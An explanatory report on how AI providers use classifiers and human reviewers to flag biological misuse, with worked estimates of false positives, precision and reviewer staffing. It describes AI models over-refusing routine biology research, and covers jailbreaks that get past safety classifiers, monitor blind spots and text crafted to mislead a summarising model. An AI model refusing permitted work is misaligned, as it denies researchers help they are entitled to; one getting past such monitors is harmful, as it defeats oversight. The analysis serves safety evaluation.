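# Human review of automated flags for biological misuse at AI providers

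## How AI providers detect biological misuse and where people come in

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Some users may try to get these models to help them make a biological weapon. To find such users, the companies run automated detectors on users' questions and the models' answers. The detectors produce flags, which are automated signals that a message, conversation or account may involve biological misuse. A virologist's ordinary work can trigger a false positive, which is a flag on activity that is not misuse. False positives are inevitable in any system of this kind, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

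A flag alone does not show what a user intends, so a person or an automated system has to decide how to respond. One option is to treat the flag as a candidate for human review. The flag brings the user to a reviewer's attention, and an identified person, the named decision-maker, decides the case and is accountable for the decision. How close current practice comes to this depends on what providers do after a detector raises a flag, and they have published parts of that process.

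### What the detectors look for

Anthropic and OpenAI both focus much of their effort on misuse by novices. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes its corresponding level, "High", as one at which a model could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. A further level, "Critical", concerns an expert pursuing a novel pathogen. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its newest models, on 17 November 2026. It rates both models High for biology and chemistry, according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

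Much of the relevant biology is dual use, meaning it can help or harm. A model that can guide a laboratory experiment might speed up work on a vaccine, but it might also help someone recreate a dangerous virus. A legitimate researcher and someone planning harm could ask the same question about why a culture keeps failing. OpenAI deliberately errs on the side of caution, so its models give the general public high-level explanations but withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the restrictions extend to help with a respiratory virus experiment or with scaling up a restricted process, though vetted life-science organisations can apply for wider access. This policy blocks some legitimate work by design, so a block is weak evidence about the person who asked.

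The detectors are mostly classifiers, programs that sort their input into categories, as a spam filter does with email. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves language models. To build them, Anthropic listed prohibited uses, uses that might be permissible but bear on the threat, and clearly permissible uses. It then generated artificial prompts and answers for each category and trained the classifiers to block the harmful exchanges and let the permitted ones through. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Because the training examples are prompts and answers, such classifiers learn to recognise text, and they can capture who wrote it and why only as far as the text reveals this.

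### Weeks of help and dozens of questions

These designs are based on the assumption that an attacker would need help repeatedly. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need "substantial and persistent guidance", with dozens of queries over weeks if not months. It reached this view after consulting Deloitte, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and experts at a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic reasons that building such a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and practical skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more bottleneck steps. For the same reason, it does not try to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

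OpenAI works from much the same premise. In the Astra card, it hypothesizes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across several steps, so a single answer that gets past one layer of defence is less of a worry. According to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, this premise led OpenAI to look for patterns of prolonged malicious use instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question.

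If the premise holds, a single message is a poor basis for judging a user. The account is the natural unit of review because it shows what the user asked before and whether they reworded requests after refusals. Here, a case is one or more flags about the same account, gathered for a person to review. The premise also implies that reviewers have some time, since a case reached two days late is still early in a two-month project. But an account doesn't always correspond to one person. One user can hold several accounts, and a business that builds on OpenAI's programming interface (API) may send the traffic of thousands of people through one. OpenAI lets such businesses attach a "safety identifier" to their traffic so that it can trace behaviour to a particular end user.

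Some evidence suggests that sustained help is much harder to extract than a single answer. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which participants tried to get a model guarded by an earlier version of its classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, four got through all eight, and each of those needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The classifiers were not the ones Anthropic later deployed, and participants had feedback from an automatic grader, which an attacker would lack. The challenge also did not test how much help someone would need to make a weapon.

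A non-expert might get a good plan from the model in a short time and then carry it out over months without further help. Anthropic writes that it is "not in a position to have a confident view" on how likely this is, and it has provisionally left such threats out of its primary analysis. It argues that someone with months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing advice than from a short exchange. That is plausible, but it rests on expert judgement rather than observed cases. Models have also improved a good deal since May 2025, and the argument becomes weaker as they get better at writing a plan in one sitting. If the short route turns out to be realistic, reviewing accounts afterwards would often come too late, and providers would have to rely mostly on blocking the answer when the user asks for it.

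### The path of a flag

The first step is a real-time block, which software handles alone. Anthropic's classifiers monitor the model's inputs and outputs and stop an answer if it falls into a prohibited category. OpenAI uses two tiers for Astra. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, partly from patterns in the model's internal activity. Conversations it flags go to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to place the response in a taxonomy of threats, and the system blocks responses that rank as high risk. For some higher-risk uses, the system can also pause an answer midway while a separate check runs.

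Detectors that are switched off produce no flags. Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites a later risk report by the company. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

Offline monitoring analyzes stored conversations after the model has answered. Because no user is waiting, a provider can use larger and slower classifiers. Anthropic says its offline monitors perform better than its real-time ones but do not let it intervene immediately, and that retention and privacy limits apply to what they cover. Their stated purposes are to find jailbreaks (prompting tricks that get a model past its safeguards), to measure how often the real-time classifiers fail, and to estimate the rate of false positives.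 These purposes all concern how well the safeguards work, and Anthropic's description mentions no person who reads what the monitors find about a given user. Someone may well do so, since estimating false positives requires judging which flags were wrong, but another model could also make that judgement.

Automated review comes next. In June 2025 OpenAI wrote that a blocked response also triggers automated review systems. By the time of the Astra card, OpenAI was describing a review of accounts, which "may be escalated for deeper automated review" if they reach defined risk thresholds. The thresholds are not public.

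Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud, has published a fuller account of its procedure, though it covers abuse in general rather than biology specifically. Its system scores each customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the conduct looks intentional, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. Such a score can be used for triage, which means sorting flags so that a person sees the most serious or most likely cases of misuse first. Flagged prompts and answers "may be sampled" for review, which a language model does by default. The wording implies that some flags get no review at all.

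OpenAI said in 2025 that it starts human review "when needed", and in the Astra card that it does so "in certain cases", but neither document gives the criteria. Microsoft states that an employee may step in when the automated review doesn't meet its confidence threshold in a complex context, or when the automated system is unavailable. The employee works on a secured workstation with a team manager's approval, and confirms or corrects the automated classification under written guidelines. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewer is also located there.

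Microsoft's rule sensibly saves labour by sending people the cases that the automated system classifies with low confidence, but cases it misclassifies with high confidence have no obvious route to human review. Customers with sensitive data can also apply for modified monitoring, which removes human review. Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate.

Once a flag is confirmed, the provider takes enforcement action against the user. OpenAI lists additional monitoring, a more restrictive configuration, a prompt to apply for trusted access, loss of access to frontier biology capabilities, and, in higher-concern cases, suspension or a ban. It may act on dual-use activity when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation toward harm. OpenAI describes account-level enforcement as a coarse tool in a dual-use field. It does not say which role makes the decision or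 which of these measures need a person's approval. Microsoft emails the customer and, except in severe or recurring cases, gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before they lose access.

The last step is referring a case to the police or another public authority. OpenAI says it "may notify relevant law enforcement" in egregious cases. Anthropic's policy, as reproduced in its safeguards report, lists the ability to escalate to law enforcement among its example techniques for dealing with a breach. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which deals at length with cyberattacks, Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Neither company states who decides which cases are egregious or when sharing is appropriate.

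### Blocking, banning and reporting

A provider decides separately whether to block an answer, whether to act against the user, and whether to tell the authorities, and it may take one of these steps without the others. *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, an article in The Decoder, relays a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer, and that some received step-by-step guides. According to the report, OpenAI suspended the accounts but told the authorities about none of the incidents.

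US law did not require one, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, which summarizes the Journal's reporting. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's safety measures had grown "significantly stronger".

In the most striking case, described in Antena 3's Romanian summary of *WSJ* reporting, a user obtained instructions for the poison ricin and then said he intended to kill his parents. OpenAI suspended that account too, without a referral. The story comes second-hand from people familiar with the matter, and someone at OpenAI may have read the exchange and thought the threat was not serious. Still, most dual-use conversations don't include a stated intention to kill, and if the story is accurate, it is hard to see why the case fell short of "egregious".

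The questions call for different evidence because mistakes have different consequences. A researcher who is wrongly blocked loses one answer, and a provider can justify a block from the text alone. A wrong ban may take away a tool that a laboratory depends on, so a ban needs some evidence of a pattern or intent. A wrong referral can send the police to an innocent biologist, and the provider cannot take it back. Before making a referral, the provider would want to know who the user is and whether the threat is credible, which no text classifier establishes. A flag strong enough to justify blocking an answer may therefore be far too weak to justify a ban, let alone a referral to the police.

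### What providers do not publish

To judge how well human review works, an outsider would want to know how many reviewers there are, what training they have, how many cases they see and how often they find the flag was wrong. OpenAI's description of account enforcement in the Astra card gives none of this information, and neither does Microsoft's page. Anthropic says it measures false positives through offline monitoring, but its description of that monitoring gives no rate for live biology flags.

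Some related figures are available. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on examples that experts in biology and cybersecurity have checked. It chose difficult examples, mixing borderline production traffic with synthetic conversations, so the monitor's performance on them doesn't show what share of real flags are mistaken. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025, of which 1,700 (about 3%) succeeded. Those figures cover bans for every reason, and only the users who chose to appeal. The same page lists 5,005 pieces of content reported to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child abuse material, so Anthropic does publish a count of referrals in at least one field.

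Providers have fair reasons for not publishing some details. Anthropic redacted its safeguards report partly to withhold information that could help attackers, and an exact threshold for escalation would be useful to anyone trying to stay below it. It is less clear how knowing the number of reviewers or the share of flags they reject would help an attacker.

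## How many flags are false

Three numbers are enough to estimate what share of flags are mistaken. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are real misuse, before any detection. The detection rate is the share of those accounts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the precision, which is the share of flagged accounts that are real misuse:

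precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The part before the division sign counts the true flags, and the part after it counts all flags, both as shares of all accounts.

### From error rates to precision

A large share of flags can be false even when the false positive rate is only 0.1%, because that rate is the share of harmless accounts that get flagged, and harmless accounts vastly outnumber harmful ones.

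In an example with invented numbers, a platform has 10 million active accounts a week, and 10 of them belong to people seeking serious harm. The detector flags 90% of the harmful accounts, which is 9, and 0.1% of the harmless ones, which is about 10,000. Of the 10,009 flags, 9 are correct, so the precision is 0.09%. Banning every flagged account would remove about 1,100 harmless users for each harmful one.

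Catching more of the harmful accounts would barely raise the precision. A detector that caught all 10 would add one true flag, and the 10,000 false ones would remain. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would help much more, but the precision would still be only 0.9%.

### A second automated stage

OpenAI and Anthropic both put a slower classifier behind a fast one. Suppose that in the constructed example the second stage keeps 90% of the true flags and passes 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 8 true and 200 false flags a week, a precision of about 4%. People could plausibly read that many. The second stage also drops about one real case, so the whole system misses about two of the ten real cases.

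Each stage multiplies the odds that an account is harmful by its detection rate divided by its false positive rate. The first stage multiplies them by 900 (0.9 ÷ 0.001) and the second by 45 (0.9 ÷ 0.02). If one account in a million is harmful to begin with, the odds after both stages are about 1 to 25.

The factor of 45 holds only if the second stage flags just 2% of the harmless accounts that the first stage flagged. Many of those accounts belong to people who write about pathogens for a living, and whatever caused the first classifier to flag them may well cause the second to do the same. If the provider measured the 2% on ordinary traffic, the figure for this group will be higher. At 20%, about 2,000 false cases would remain and the precision would drop to 0.4%. Correlation between the stages also helps a little, because the second stage is likely to catch a blatant request that the first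 stage caught. But this saves at most the one true flag that the second stage would otherwise lose, while the number of false cases can grow many times over.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers share mistakes. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the bioinformatics company LatchBio tested six openly available safety classifiers on 40 routine research tasks and 33 disguised threats. Five of the six refused the same four routine tasks, including a gene drive against malaria and a toolkit for engineering *Salmonella*. Given each classifier's overall refusal rate on routine tasks, independent errors would be expected to produce that much agreement on fewer than one of the 40. Most of the six are general-purpose filters, so two classifiers built for biology could share fewer mistakes.

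Anthropic's researchers have tried to reduce the overlap by using different kinds of stages. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paired an ordinary classifier with a linear probe, a calculation on the guarded model's internal activity that takes little compute. The scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the pair blocked more attacks than either did alone. However, the researchers measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so the result is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms.

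In their final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refuses 0.05% of all traffic. The second stage therefore clears about 99% of what it receives. This is better than the 98% in the constructed example, partly because the first stage is permissive and sends on a lot of traffic that is easy to clear.

### An unknown base rate

The number of harmful accounts in the example, ten, is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The table changes only that number and keeps both detectors the same.

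| Harmful accounts a week, of 10 million | Precision after first stage | Cases left after second stage | Precision after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009% | 201 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 208 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 281 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 1,010 | 80% |

With 1,000 harmful accounts, a case that survived both stages would be fairly strong evidence against the user. With only one harmful account, reviewers would clear about 200 people for each real case, and in some weeks they would have no real case to find. The workload is nearly the same in the first two rows, so a provider can't infer the base rate from the size of its queue.

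Public reporting doesn't show how many flags are false either. The Wall Street Journal's count of hundreds of ChatGPT users includes only those OpenAI noticed, and someone who asks about a poison may not be planning to use it.

### Published error rates

Most published figures are refusal rates, meaning the share of traffic a classifier blocked, whether or not anyone checked that the blocked requests were harmless. Because misuse is rare, the refusal rate on general traffic is a reasonable estimate of the false positive rate. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, harmful queries would make up at most one in 50 refusals, even if one query in 100,000 were harmful.

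Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) published the first detailed figures for Anthropic's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*, whose title refers to Anthropic's list of permitted and prohibited uses. Their prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, because they had tuned it to put resistance to attack above almost everything else. An improved version covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74%. A version covering only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

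These figures differ so much partly because developers can adjust a classifier's false positive rate. The classifier gives each item a score, and they choose the score at which it blocks. Sharma and colleagues capped the false positives they would accept on test conversations, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those caps. At those thresholds, the detection rate was above 95% on jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data. A low false positive rate could mean a good classifier or a lenient threshold, and a reader needs the detection rate at the same threshold to tell which.

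Anthropic reported a much higher false-positive rate on specialist questions in its May 2025 safeguards report. After it retrained a classifier on newly discovered jailbreaks, attackers' success on later red-teaming prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic attributed the rise to heavier blocking of general biology and expected that more harmless biology in the training data would reduce false positives. The questions came from GPQA, a science exam for testing models, rather than from users.

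Newer documents provide less data for calculating how many flags are false. The error rates in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card come from deliberately difficult conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model has the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5. Its executive summary discusses false positives only for cybersecurity, where it states that there will be fewer than Fable 5 had at launch but gives no rate.

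According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut biology "fallbacks" by about 85% in testing. In a fallback, a classifier fires and the system hands the request to a less capable model. Without the starting rate, we can't convert the 85% into a false positive rate, because a fall from 10% to 1.5% and one from 1% to 0.15% are both cuts of 85%.

Appeal figures are not a good measure of how many biological misuse flags are false, because they cover bans of every kind and miss users who never appealed. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals were about 11% of appeals, up from about 3% in the previous half-year, but 0.4% of bans.

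### Messages, conversations and accounts

The published rates also measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is a share of queries, measured over a month of live traffic in a test that did not affect users. The earlier 0.38% is a share of conversations. Cunningham and colleagues describe their rate as substantially lower, but a conversation can contain many queries. If conversations averaged five queries each, 0.05% of queries could be as much as 0.25% of conversations. The two classifiers also covered different weapons.

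Refusal rates on live traffic for four of the same researchers' systems allow a better comparison. The previous-generation design refused 0.073% of traffic and the final one 0.050%. On this common measure the improvement is about a third, much smaller than the nearly eightfold improvement suggested by the headline figures. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but they cost more to run, and red-teamers found serious weaknesses in them at a higher rate.

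Converting a rate per message into a rate per account requires knowing how the false flags are spread across accounts. If each harmless message has the same independent chance p of being flagged, an account that sends n harmless messages has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one false flag. Suppose that 10 million accounts each send 20 harmless messages in a week and the detector flags 0.05% of them, producing 100,000 false flags. If the flags fall at random, they hit nearly 100,000 different accounts, about 1% of the total, but if they all fall on accounts whose every message sets off the detector, they hit only 5,000. A team that reviews accounts could face either workload at the same rate per message.

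The detection rate also depends on the unit, because someone who needs dozens of answers can be caught on any of them. A classifier that caught only 10% of harmful messages would still flag at least one message in a series of 30 about 96% of the time, if its errors were independent. They may not be independent, because an attacker with a jailbreak that works on one question will probably reuse it on the next. In that case, later messages add little to the chance of detection.

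This is why the constructed example counts accounts throughout. Replacing the 0.1% per account in its formula with 0.05% per query would appear to halve the false flags, but the real number of flagged accounts could be several times higher.

### Who bears the false flags

A false positive rate averaged over all users hides how unevenly false flags are distributed. If biologists hold 0.5% of the accounts in the constructed example and receive 80% of the 10,000 weekly false flags, then 8,000 of the 50,000 biologists get a false flag in any given week. That is 16% of biologists, compared with about 0.02% of other users.

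LatchBio's test suggests that real flags do cluster in this way. The routine tasks that its six classifiers refused most often all contained the name of a disease or a recognisable hazard, and four of the six refused an Ebola diagnostic test. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but also refused 22 of the 40 routine tasks. Its category for indiscriminate weapons was triggered 34 times by legitimate research and 3 times by actual threats. LatchBio suspects that the classifiers react to the names and not to the actual request, though it could inspect the reasoning of only one of them.

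About half of Llama Guard 4's flags were right, but that share was inflated because the test set contained almost as many threats as routine tasks. If one biology request in 10,000 were a threat, the same false-positive and false-negative rates would mean that only about 0.01% of flags were right.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives, because it would otherwise have had to delay the model by weeks or months. It expected far fewer everyday health questions, coursework and clinical tasks to fall back to a weaker model after the August update. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and the company acknowledges that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* also acknowledges that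 the company's most capable model isn't yet usable for life science research tasks.

Those researchers may not appear in Anthropic's error figures, because the company defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, and dual-use research is inside that scope. When the classifier diverts a vaccine developer's question about growing a virus, it has worked as designed, even though the event is a false positive judged by what the user was doing. Similarly, in its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic counts blocking 72.3% of the prompts or answers in a test of practical virology as evidence of good coverage, but a working virologist blocked for asking similar questions would consider it an error.

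Individual complaints are consistent with this, but they can't show how common the problem is, because frustrated users have more reason to post than satisfied ones. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum, a self-described virologist in Taiwan reports being blocked after asking whether acidity inside cells changes during an enterovirus infection. A diabetes researcher complains of an extra check on every turn of the conversation, and a doctoral student in immunology says the restrictions affect half of their work. A press report from June, before the August update, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz of the Jackson Laboratory as saying that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer". Except for Unutmaz's, these complaints are anonymous and nobody has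 checked them.

Several people in the forum thread complain that they pay for their own subscriptions and that their universities have no institutional account through which to apply for wider access. If that is common, the burden falls hardest on small laboratories and on scientists in poorer countries. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists should help, since it accepts individuals as well as organisations, according to the company's card for Fable 5.1. Verification can also reduce the reviewers' workload, because relaxing the detectors for a vetted virologist removes a steady source of false flags.

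A false flag can also lead to more refusals later. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Astra may then stop answering a wrongly flagged researcher's ordinary questions, and the logged refusals could make the account look worse to the next reviewer.

### What a low count leaves out

Anthropic's review of the contractor platforms where its blocking classifiers had not been running produced many flags but very few true ones. The Next Web reports that the company ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on every message people had sent there in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of potentially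 dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

Many of the red-teaming flags were probably right about the text, since red-teamers set out to obtain harmful answers, but the red-teaming wasn't misuse. A precision at or near zero for the 62 is what the formula predicts when hardly anyone is trying to do harm, but it would also result if someone had been trying and Sonnet 5 had missed it. Staff read those transcripts because the model had flagged them, so their review can't show what it missed.

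The same problem affects any count of confirmed misuse. The count is the number of harmful accounts multiplied by the detection rate and by the share of real cases that reviewers recognise, and reviewers tend to miss things they rarely see. Eight confirmed cases in a week could mean that 10 people tried and the system caught most of them. It could also mean that 1,000 people tried, using a method that gets past the system more than 99% of the time. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report leave the same uncertainty, because the company detected all of them. Lenders have a related gap in their data, since they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

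Reading a random sample of unflagged accounts gives only a very imprecise estimate of how much misuse the flags miss, because misuse is so rare. When a sample of n accounts contains no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged accounts on a platform with 10 million accounts, recognised misuse perfectly and found none, there could still be up to about 3,000 missed accounts.

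Providers can learn more by planting attacks and counting how many the detectors catch. Anthropic planned to do this by running its monitoring classifiers over the traffic of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. The resulting detection rate applies to the attacks that testers thought of, and real attackers may have better ones. When Cunningham and colleagues put an earlier two-stage system through such a programme, no participant found one jailbreak that got the model to answer every target question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

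## How many cases people can review

In the constructed example, two automated stages leave about 208 cases a week for people to read. Suppose a reviewer spends 45 minutes on each case, including reading the account's earlier conversations and writing a decision, and has 25 hours a week left for this after meetings, training and breaks. The cases take 156 hours a week, or 6.2 reviewers' work, so the provider needs seven reviewers. Without the second stage, people would have to review 10,009 flags a week, which would take about 300 reviewers.

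The reading time and the weekly hours are both assumptions. At 15 minutes a case, the provider would need three reviewers, and at two hours it would need 17. The share of false flags that the second stage passes matters at least as much. If it passes 20% instead of 2%, because it makes the same mistakes as the first stage, about 2,000 cases would reach people and the provider would need about 60 reviewers.

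### When flags rise by a fifth

Seven reviewers can clear about 233 cases a week, and 208 usually arrive. If flags rise by 20%, about 250 cases arrive each week and the backlog grows by about 16 a week. After six months, about 420 cases are waiting, and a new case waits almost two weeks if the reviewers take them in order, which is a long time if an attacker's project lasts two months. An eighth reviewer would raise capacity to about 267 cases a week, only 17 more than arrive, so the backlog would take about as long to clear as it took to build.

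Waits start to grow before the team reaches full capacity because cases arrive unevenly. Reviewers can't use a free hour on Monday to handle 15 cases that arrive together on Thursday. The busier the team is on average, the fewer spare hours it has to clear a backlog like that.

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer and cases that arrive at random and vary in length. If u is the share of capacity in use, the average wait is the average case length × u ÷ (1 − u). With 45-minute cases, the average wait is 45 minutes at 50% use, nearly seven hours at 90% and about 74 hours, or three weeks of reading time, at 99%. Waits are much shorter when seven reviewers share one queue, because whoever is free takes the next case. 208 cases use 89% of the seven reviewers' capacity, and at that level the average wait in the same kind of model is only about 40 minutes.

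That result depends on cases arriving independently, and flags probably don't. Thousands of people may ask about the same virus after an outbreak, or a provider may change a classifier. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher complains that Claude's sensitivity to biology questions fluctuates even within a single model release. This is one user's impression, but if it is right, reviewers' workload can jump even when nothing about the users has changed. The table shows how long seven reviewers would need to work through 50 extra cases.

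| Cases in a normal week | Capacity in use | Spare capacity, cases a week | Weeks to clear 50 extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 75% | 58 | 0.9 |
| 208 | 89% | 25 | 2 |
| 222 | 95% | 11 | 4.4 |
| 229 | 98% | 4 | 12 |
| 250 | 107% | none | never |

Some surges are much larger than 50. The 1,197 transcripts from Anthropic's scan of its contractor platforms would have taken seven reviewers about five weeks if they had done nothing else.

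Absences have a similar effect. With one of the seven on holiday, the other six clear 200 cases a week, and the queue grows even at the normal load. A team with enough hours over a month may therefore still be short on a given day. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset for research on dividing cases between people and software, sets capacity separately for each analyst and each batch of cases, and can make a fraction of the analysts absent from any batch.

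### When staffing sets the threshold

The quickest way to reduce reviewers' workload is to raise the score at which the second stage passes a flag to a person. This costs nothing and takes effect the same day, but some real cases will score below the new threshold and not reach a reviewer. The next table continues the constructed example, with 10 harmful accounts a week. The second row shows the setting used so far, and the others are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

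| False flags the second stage passes | True flags it keeps | Cases a week | Reviewers needed | Harmful accounts missed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 509 | 16 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 90% | 208 | 7 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 70% | 106 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 55 | 2 | 5.5 |

A manager who budgets for four reviewers is in effect choosing to miss 3.7 of the 10 harmful accounts, though the budget doesn't show this. This can happen without anyone intending it, because when flags increase and the queue grows, an engineer adjusts the threshold until the team can keep up.

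The effect of having fewer reviewers is hard to notice because the usual measures improve. Going from seven reviewers to two raises precision from about 4% to 8% and shortens the queue, but it also nearly triples the number of missed accounts. Those accounts never become cases, so they don't appear in any report on the team's work.

It is safer for the provider to decide first how much misuse it is prepared to miss, then set the threshold, and then work out the staffing. If it can't hire enough people, it can still have a named person approve a higher threshold, with the expected misses written down. It would also need to test what falls below the threshold, as banks do with their own alerts.

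Adding enough reviewers to move from the second row of the table to the first would cost about $22,500 a week, at an assumed $100 an hour, and catch 0.6 more harmful accounts, or about $36,000 for each extra account. Dropping the second stage and reading all 10,009 flags would cost about $800,000 for each extra account. Most such accounts would never lead to an attack, so $800,000 may be too much to justify, but $36,000 looks cheap if even one account in a thousand would otherwise have led to a serious attack.

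The table overstates the danger of a high threshold mainly for careless users. An attacker who needs help for eight weeks gives the system eight chances to catch them. If the weeks were independent, even the strictest setting, which catches 4.5 accounts in 10 each week, would have a 99% chance of catching the attacker at least once. But as with repeated messages, a jailbreak that works once will probably work again, so the extra weeks help less against someone who has one.

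Providers can also use different thresholds for blocking and review. Anthropic deliberately blocks some content that is very likely benign, as what it calls a safety margin around harmful and dual-use material. That may be reasonable when an automatic block passes the question to another model, but if every such block also went to a person, reviewers would spend most of their time on content that is very likely benign.

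A better classifier reduces the review load without the same sacrifice. For its August update to Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules for permitted and prohibited content, with feedback from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. Anthropic does not report how much the new version misses, so part of the fall in biology fallbacks may have come from a more lenient boundary.

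### Ranking and grouping

A provider can rank all cases by severity multiplied by likelihood and have reviewers work from the top, instead of discarding low-scoring cases. Suppose one case has a 10% chance of being real and concerns a poison that might kill five people, while another has a 1% chance and concerns a contagious pathogen that might kill 10,000. The expected deaths are 0.5 and 100, so reviewers would see the less likely case first, whereas a queue sorted by likelihood alone would put it second.

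When more cases arrive than the team can read, ranking has the same effect as a higher threshold. With 250 arrivals a week and room for 233, reviewers never reach the bottom 17 or so. Setting aside a few hours for the oldest cases prevents them from waiting forever, but leaves less time for the highest-ranked ones. Ranking by severity also works against legitimate virologists. Their accounts will keep rising to the top of the queue because they study the most dangerous pathogens, and reviewers will keep clearing them.

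The likelihoods are hard to estimate. A classifier's score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of misuse, and checking whether it does requires comparing scores with the outcomes of many cases. With about eight real cases a week, that would take a long time.

Grouping flags by account removes duplicate work. If a user sets off the detector 30 times in a week, one reviewer reads one case instead of 30 reviewers each reading a fragment. The figure of 208 cases already includes this saving. A grouped case takes longer to read than a single flag, and it covers only one account. Someone who spreads questions over five accounts produces five small cases, each of which may look harmless.

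Which users get reviewed also depends on the rule for opening a grouped case. Anthropic states in its terms for free research credits that it takes action whenever an organisation's prompts reach its thresholds for the violation rate. A rate treats large and small users fairly when violations come from general carelessness, but it can hide one bad user in a large organisation. Thirty harmful prompts among a million are 0.003%, while two false flags among a student's hundred prompts are 2%. For biological misuse, a provider would want to count serious flags per end user as well as measure the rate.

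### Making each case quicker to read

An AI summary of the account could shorten the reading. If it cut the average from 45 minutes to 20, three reviewers could handle the 208 cases. The reviewer would then depend on what the summary includes. A user could write text meant to mislead the summarising model, and a model that misread a conversation when flagging it may misread it again when summarising it. It helps to link each claim in the summary to the original messages, and to have reviewers read a random share of cases in full and compare them with the summaries.

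Many flags don't need a biologist. Suppose generalists screen every case in 15 minutes and close 80% of them, and biologists spend 90 minutes on each of the remaining 42. The work falls from 156 hours to about 114, and the provider needs three generalists and three biologists instead of seven people who can do both jobs. This saves only one position, but biologists who can recognise a weapons project are probably much harder to hire than generalists. The risk is that a generalist may close a case because each question looks ordinary, when a biologist would have seen that together the questions form a production process. If generalists wrongly closed one real case in 10, the system would miss about 0.8 more harmful accounts a week.

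A provider can also have its customers review flagged cases. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of that model, describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a new system that lets companies keep their data on cloud infrastructure they control. By default, the customer then does any human review. This leaves Anthropic with fewer cases to review and protects confidential work. A pharmaceutical company also knows better than Anthropic which of its staff should be asking about a toxin. But the customer's reviewer may be judging a colleague, and has an interest in not finding a problem. The customer also can't see whether the same person is asking related questions elsewhere.

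### Reading what no detector flagged

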